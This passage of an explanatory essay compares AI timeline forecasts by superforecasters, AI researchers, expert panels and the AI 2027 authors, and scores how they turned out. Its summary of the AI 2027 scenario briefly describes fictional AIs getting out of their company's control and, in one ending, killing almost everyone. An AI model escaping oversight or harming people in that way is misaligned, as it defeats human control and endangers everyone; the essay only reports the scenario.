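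At least one entrant, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that Cotra's model should produce earlier dates, in the critique of biological anchors discussed in the previous section. The critique won no prize, but on timelines it has held up better than the essay that shared first prize. Yudkowsky's claim that the truth lay in the other direction remains unproven for the risk of catastrophe.

His explanation is harder to confirm than the pattern. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many of the 135 entries argued for earlier dates or greater danger, and if few did, sceptical winners were likely whatever the judges preferred. The awards are also a poor guide to what the judges came to believe, since Schukraft wrote that the winning essays together had not moved the judges' views "a ton".

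## How superforecasters and AI researchers compared, and how their forecasts turned out

Critics of the communities' timelines often object that better-qualified people expect AGI much later. They usually mean AI researchers, who know the technology, or superforecasters, who have predicted other things accurately. Both groups have published forecasts for AGI and for nearer milestones, and enough of the nearer forecasts can now be checked to show how well each group judged the pace of AI.

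### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity. The participants worked in teams, discussed the questions in four stages and competed for cash. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree. They did not, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on timelines with FRI, reports that they disagreed most about AI.

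For AGI, FRI asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by a given year.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists among the experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

*Median answers in each group.*

A second question set four tests for a single "advanced AI" system instead of relying on Bostrom's judgement. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Both groups were very unsure, with 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 and 2029 to 2097.

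Critics who say that superforecasters expected AGI later are right about 2022. But the samples were tiny, especially the group of five AI specialists, and the superforecasters did not form their views independently of the communities. One team cited Cotra's 2022 revision and Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities, which it called "very thoughtful numbers". Participants who gave later dates argued that deep learning would need another breakthrough, or that after 75 years of over-optimistic predictions, people should be wary of extrapolating from two impressive years. One team admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

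Participants also forecast some of the quantities in Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive based on when someone could afford to train it. If the superforecasters' answers replace Cotra's but her estimate of the computation required is kept, the model gives about a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs gave 8%, 46% and 78%. The superforecasters evidently expected affordable training compute to grow more slowly than she did. It has since grown much faster than she expected, so their forecast was less accurate than hers.

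After the tournament, FRI put some similar questions to the participants without offering prizes. The superforecasters had given AGI a 21% chance by 2050, but now gave it only 13% by 2070. These answers may be consistent, because the new question defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. The answers about economic growth were inconsistent. FRI asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 3.8%, but it was only 3% when FRI asked about the same growth by 2100 without mentioning transformative AI. The experts' answers fell from 16% to 10%. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so people must have been responding partly to the label, apparently including superforecasters with good records on elections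 and wars.

Some other skilled forecasters also disagreed with the superforecasters. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and close links to effective altruism, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It used a different definition of AGI, based on a demanding Turing test, and had seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed. Even so, its 31% is too far from the superforecasters' 1% for either figure to represent a consensus among good forecasters.

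### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues four times. It received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The main question is when machines will be able to outperform people at every task if science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the 2016 median at 2061 and the 2022 median at almost the same date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a much earlier median, 2047, in the 2023 survey.

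The following table sets these dates beside the communities' best-known estimates from the same years.

| Who | When | Target | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines better at every task | 2061 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | about 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
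| Tournament experts | October 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 2060 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |

Cotra and Karnofsky were not outliers. Karnofsky gave the same date as the researchers, but theirs was for a harder target, so some of them may have expected transformative AI sooner than he did. His agreement with them is not independent evidence, because he had used an earlier survey as one of his sources. But it means a critic in 2021 could not fairly have told him to listen to AI researchers.

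The surveys' other main question asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation*, and a critic could have quoted the answers to that one instead. The gap between the two medians was 69 years in 2023, as described in the first section, and it had been wider a year earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2022 median for every occupation was 2164, which was 104 years later than the median for every task. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both sets of answers and showing how widely individuals differ. That would make the headline date later than 2047 and the result much harder to quote.

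Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 took part, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts offered them payment, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. Only 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in smarter-than-human machines. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected human-level AI earlier, so their under-representation made the survey's forecast date slightly later than it would otherwise have been. These checks on who replied don't show that the forecasts are good, and Grace herself sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She recommends treating them as rough estimates.

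### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The charge that the communities are outliers is more accurate for the period since 2025. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the panel had 339 experts.

In April and May 2026, four years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the experts and superforecasters when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert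 gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't moves the experts' median to about 2057, though multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. The AI safety leaders who attended the February 2026 summit gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate 90% of jobs, so the two groups disagree by two decades or more.

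By the same arithmetic, the LEAP experts' forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In 2016, Karnofsky treated a 10% chance within 20 years as enough to justify making AI risk a priority. Someone who defers to the panel can reject the summit's median, but can't cite the panel to dismiss early AGI as a fringe idea.

LEAP's questions have caused confusion too. In an earlier round, FRI asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which FRI's report presented as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal pointed out that predicting how the panel will vote is different from predicting rapid progress. An expert could be certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower,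 while believing that rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. FRI corrected the wording, as a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* noted with approval.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that the clearest misses were on AI. Each percentage below is the probability a group gave in 2022 to a result that AI later achieved.

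| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they also gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong, so the misses are not independent, but they are all large underestimates.

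Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The caution that hurt the superforecasters on AI seems to have helped them on other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture, the experts more so. Taken individually, neither superforecasters nor experts could beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, though FRI notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such a formula.

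Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored a later set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He included his own forecasts, several of which he had made as a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025.

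| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with known answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
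| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's, so most of the panel missed by more. Progress on time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, outpaced the panel's forecasts almost immediately. In the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the best model to manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

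He gives two reasons for his errors, neither of which depends on beliefs about AGI. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the step from 2% to 4% is the same size as the one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects each step to add two points will guess far too low.

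Todd belongs to the community whose forecasts are in dispute, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has an obvious interest in finding that the sceptics were too slow. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and graded some of his looser statements himself. He judges the company leaders generously. He counts it as a small error that what they promised in six months took between six and 18, but a delay of up to three times the promised period would be a large error in a forecast of AGI in five years. The LEAP forecasts are better evidence, because he and the others recorded them in advance. FRI's scoring of the tournament supports the same conclusion about superforecasters.

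Some people in and around the communities made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey whose respondents largely held views common in AI safety. They forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd rates the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

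#### A famous open problem

The most striking miss was the researchers' forecast about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, about 30 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow.

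A year before that survey, researchers' median forecast for machines that could outdo people at *every* task was 2047. The two dates suggest that many respondents answered each question separately, without a settled picture of how AI would develop. Both dates could still be right, since even a superhuman mathematician might need years to solve a problem that has defeated everyone else.

The LEAP experts did better in 2025, when they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help solve one, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. The doubters argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd had made a similar distinction between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and put the chance of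 a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Scott Aaronson, who wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was far off, recalls that sceptical computer scientists used to say that exactly this achievement would be the time to panic. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people insist that they never doubted AI could do what it has just done and ask to be woken for the next thing. The complaint is fair to anyone who set this test and then changed it without saying so, but not to someone who always said that AGI required more than mathematics.

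Forecasters also underestimated AI's ability to forecast. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, judged that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close, partly because AI had started to solve important open problems in mathematics. The month before, FRI had announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark.

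### From test scores to an AGI date

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most of the forecasters he discusses expected no large effect on GDP or employment by autumn 2026, and there has been none. AI companies' revenue grew faster than most of them predicted, but higher revenue at a few firms is far from AI doing most of the world's work. FrontierMath scores do not measure how well AI handles long, messy work in ordinary firms, which matters to anyone who defines AGI by the jobs it could do.

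The superforecasters in the tournament gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, but they gave only about a 3% chance that the world economy would grow 15% in any year by then. Most of them expected AGI this century without growth that fast, so they disagreed with the communities about AGI's economic effects as well as its timing. Their poor record on benchmarks counts at least a little against their AGI dates, because they underestimated the technology those dates depend on. It is much weaker evidence that they are wrong about growth.

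FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and the chances they gave of a catastrophe by 2100. The tournament's AGI question first comes due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the AI specialists gave 9%. If he does, both groups will have been surprised, the superforecasters much more so. Otherwise, the result will hardly show which group forecast better.

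## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' changing forecasts

Most forecasters in 2025 underestimated how much AI would improve over the following year, but one widely read forecast overestimated it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how an American company might build superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had worked at MIRI; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, who turned their draft into a readable story. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted that AI models would reason in written steps, that America would restrict chip exports and that training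 runs would cost $100 million.

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025, AI agents can order a burrito but bungle many other tasks. By March 2027, OpenBrain's AIs have taken over its programming, and China has stolen one of its models. By September, an AI is better than people at AI research, and in October an insider tells the press that this AI is out of control. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company regains control of its AIs, and a small group of technology executives and American officials ends up with most of the power.

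### A title that named the most likely year

None of the five had a median forecast as early as the story's dates. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no." He gave a range for himself and the others, while Kokotajlo and Lifland gave specific years. The table also includes the forecasters who worked only on the timelines model behind the story.

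| Forecaster | Event | Median in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| Alexander, Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author on the model | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Three forecasters at the firm FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |

The title made more sense when the project began, because 2027 was then Kokotajlo's median forecast. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, when Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him that AI would still have several gaps to close after it mastered the existing tests. The team kept the story's dates because 2027 was still his most likely year and, Alexander added, "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five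 possible futures would be slower.

AI 2027 moves fast partly because of how its authors wrote it. They drafted one period, asked what would most plausibly happen next, and continued from there. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's views and not the institute's, compared this to planning a building project on the assumption that nothing goes wrong. A war over Taiwan, a scandal or a new law may each be unlikely, but some such surprise will probably happen, and most cause delays. The researcher predicted in April 2025 that people would later call the scenario too fast, and wished its authors had warned of this more visibly.

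In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his median forecast was now around 2030. When his team released a new forecasting model the following month, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling" from a prediction that AI would probably automate coding by 2027. By then, some officials were saying that forecasts of imminent AGI had failed altogether.

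*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected that journalists had compared an old mode with something close to a new median. Several had also attributed a date from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers were right that both men's forecasts had moved later, but wrong about the original dates. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It added a note to the scenario's opening page only in November 2025, seven months after publication.

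Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* was a mistake. In the December 2025 LessWrong thread about Open Philanthropy, he wrote that it sacrificed credibility "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", for short-term gains that would hurt people who were more cooperative. He hadn't complained earlier because he didn't expect anyone to listen. A member of the team replied that the team had interviewed him for advice early in the project, before choosing a title, and would probably have picked another if he had objected. This member had for a while favored *What Superintelligence Looks Like* and argued for it. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong defended the date, arguing that people who expect AGI that soon should say so loudly, so that others can act on it and can correct them if it doesn't happen.

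Another participant thought the title would hardly matter. If AI had changed so much by the end of 2027 that nobody still saw it as a "normal technology", a phrase from a rival 2025 essay, people would forgive the date. If it hadn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have helped. That may be right about the scenario's reception in 2028, but people began misunderstanding it long before then, because most people see only a forecast's title, and this one gave a year without a probability.

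### From a 15-minute task to a superhuman coder

The scenario depends on AI taking over programming and so speeding up its own development. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) calls such an AI a superhuman coder. It must do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. It doesn't have to decide what to research.

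Their simpler method extends a trend that METR measures. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. The AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on only a few data points. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on such a graph "a great place for a forecast to start". Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

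They also had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, largely because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, so a model needs a longer horizon on them to be equally useful in practice.

Finally, they allowed for the trend to speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They suspected that the skills needed for a one-month project are nearly enough for a two-month project, whereas going from a one-day project to a two-day project requires more new skills.

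To see how much this matters, start with 15 minutes and take Jurkovic's target. A month and a half is about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings away. At a constant 4.5 months each, ten doublings take 45 months, until December 2028. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 29 months

and the date is August 2027. Lifland's target of ten years, or 20,000 working hours, takes 16.3 doublings.

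| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months, as from 2019 to 2025 | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Starts at 4.5 months, each doubling 10% faster | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The shape of the curve affects the forecast far more than the choice of target does. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve AI reaches it only eight months later.

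The full model added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. It also included increasing help from AI with the research, which made every date earlier. With all the uncertainties included, the median was 2027 for both forecasters.

They preferred a more complicated method. They first estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, and then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as handling huge codebases or working without automatic feedback. This gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Each then moved their forecast one to two years later to allow for war, recession or faults in the model.

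### titotal's critique

The physicist who blogs as titotal, and who also corrected the wording of the LEAP survey, examined the model's code in June 2025 and wrote a long, severe critique, mainly of the accelerating curve.

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, any number of doublings takes no more than 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. For 2030 the formula gives a complex number, which is meaningless as a time horizon. The curve becomes infinite whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. The forecasters had given this curve a probability of at least 40% and had fixed the speed-up at 10%, without allowing for other values such as 5% or 15%.

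titotal also argued that the data did very little to determine the result. METR had 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. As for RE-Bench, Lifland and Jurkovic had described fitting a curve to past scores, but the code did not use it. The forecasters had entered the date by hand, and their dates differed substantially from the curve's. Even a graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

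Another test was to run the model backwards. Its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2022 had run at about 60% of its normal speed, slower than if researchers had had no AI at all. titotal objected to people "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and basing life decisions on them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They admitted that the graph misrepresented the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. But they defended making informed guesses about several things that obviously affect the date and for which nobody has good data, because they thought leaving them out would be worse. They still believed their model was the "least bad" available, and said it would give more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 even without any built-in acceleration.

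A LessWrong user answered that being the least bad forecast is no defence. The user had come to see the model as a set of functions that the forecasters had adjusted to match their own intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do that but probably had done so to some extent. He added that the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's beliefs. *Timelines Forecast* now carries a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

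Corrections moved the dates later. Lifland's revised model, published that June, gave medians of 2029 and 2030 by its two methods. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a further mistake in the original code. They had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow exponentially. In their example, it grows from 10% to 750% at the superhuman coder, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway. The code applied the growth to the whole multiplier instead and gave 3.06. This mistake made the model's median about nine months too early. It also explains why titotal found that the model implied research once ran below its normal speed, which the intended formula can never imply.

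titotal was right that the data did not single out 2027. The critique does much less damage to the claim that 2027 was possible. To show how many stories fit the data, titotal drew six curves without endorsing any of them, and most reached a superhuman coder within ten years. Someone who had simply extended METR's long-run trend, the most cautious of the obvious choices, would have got 2031 or 2034.

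#### What the horizons did next

That cautious choice has turned out to be too slow. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, partly to keep up with better models. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

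Starting from one hour, 20 months of growth gives about 7 hours if horizons double every seven months, 22 hours if they double every 4.5 months, and 48 hours on the accelerating curve. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, but 27 hours fits a short doubling time much better than the old trend. It does not settle whether doublings are getting faster, which was the real dispute. It also does not show how long a horizon is enough, since METR's tasks come with clear instructions and much of the work inside an AI company does not.

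### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored how fast each measured quantity had moved relative to the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half speed. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and thought most of the scenario's unquantified predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
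|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the shared graph | 100% | 66% |
| 80% time horizon, against the model itself | 100% | 104% |

The last two rows show how the faulty graph could mislead readers. Time horizons grew as fast as the model required for the story's dates, but anyone who compared them with the curve Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared would have concluded that progress was a third too slow.

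The total depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a higher figure, 75% or 84%, depending on whether one takes the mean or the median. But the total combines data-centre construction and company revenue with how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole scenario. The total can therefore be high even if that speed-up falls far short of the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate was that the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point, mainly because they had overestimated it at the start of 2025.

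At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. An adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, with more data, the forecasters raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

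### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Both men had once expected AGI much later, and the delays that made headlines in early 2026 were small compared with their earlier revisions. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, both inferred from a probability he gave for 2040. It was 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, soon after he joined OpenAI. In 2021 Lifland shared Karnofsky's forecast of about 2060, partly because he assumed that people who work on AI safety lean towards early dates. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU tests, and reached 2031 by April 2025.

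In July 2025, Lifland had moved his forecast later because of the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his later because events were lagging behind the scenario. In December they replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI taking over coding and then research, and estimates how much effective compute each stage requires. They also replaced the superhuman coder with a somewhat easier milestone, the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their milestone for AGI became the "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

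| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

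The forecasts still depended heavily on judgement. In January 2026 Lifland's date for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's. His date for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought AI would improve faster after automating coding than the model predicted.

#### April: better coding models

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward by about a year and a half. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Programmers were also paying for AI coding tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

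Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation with a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. He may have been right, but this part of the shift in his forecast was based on his impression of one model rather than a measurement.

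#### August: a way around time horizons

By summer the team had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon, if any, corresponded to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two more methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

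The method assumes that the gain above normal speed, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20, so the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at five months each, which gives May 2028.

The forecast's weak point is its starting value. Anthropic's employees had estimated their uplift at 4, while METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that these figures were probably too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

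The three methods gave similar dates, which somewhat reassured the team. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo put his median date for the automation of coding at November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. Their ranges were still very wide. Lifland's middle 80% ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he gave a one-in-ten chance that automating coding would take more than 44 years.

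### METR's report and the return to 2027

On 10 November 2026, less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The milestone is more demanding than automating coding, because research also requires choosing what to try. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The November update also put the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

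They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models, at least on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

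The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration still under way. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is close to the speedup Lifland and colleagues used, with AI making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Their figure put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario on the measure that had been furthest behind it.

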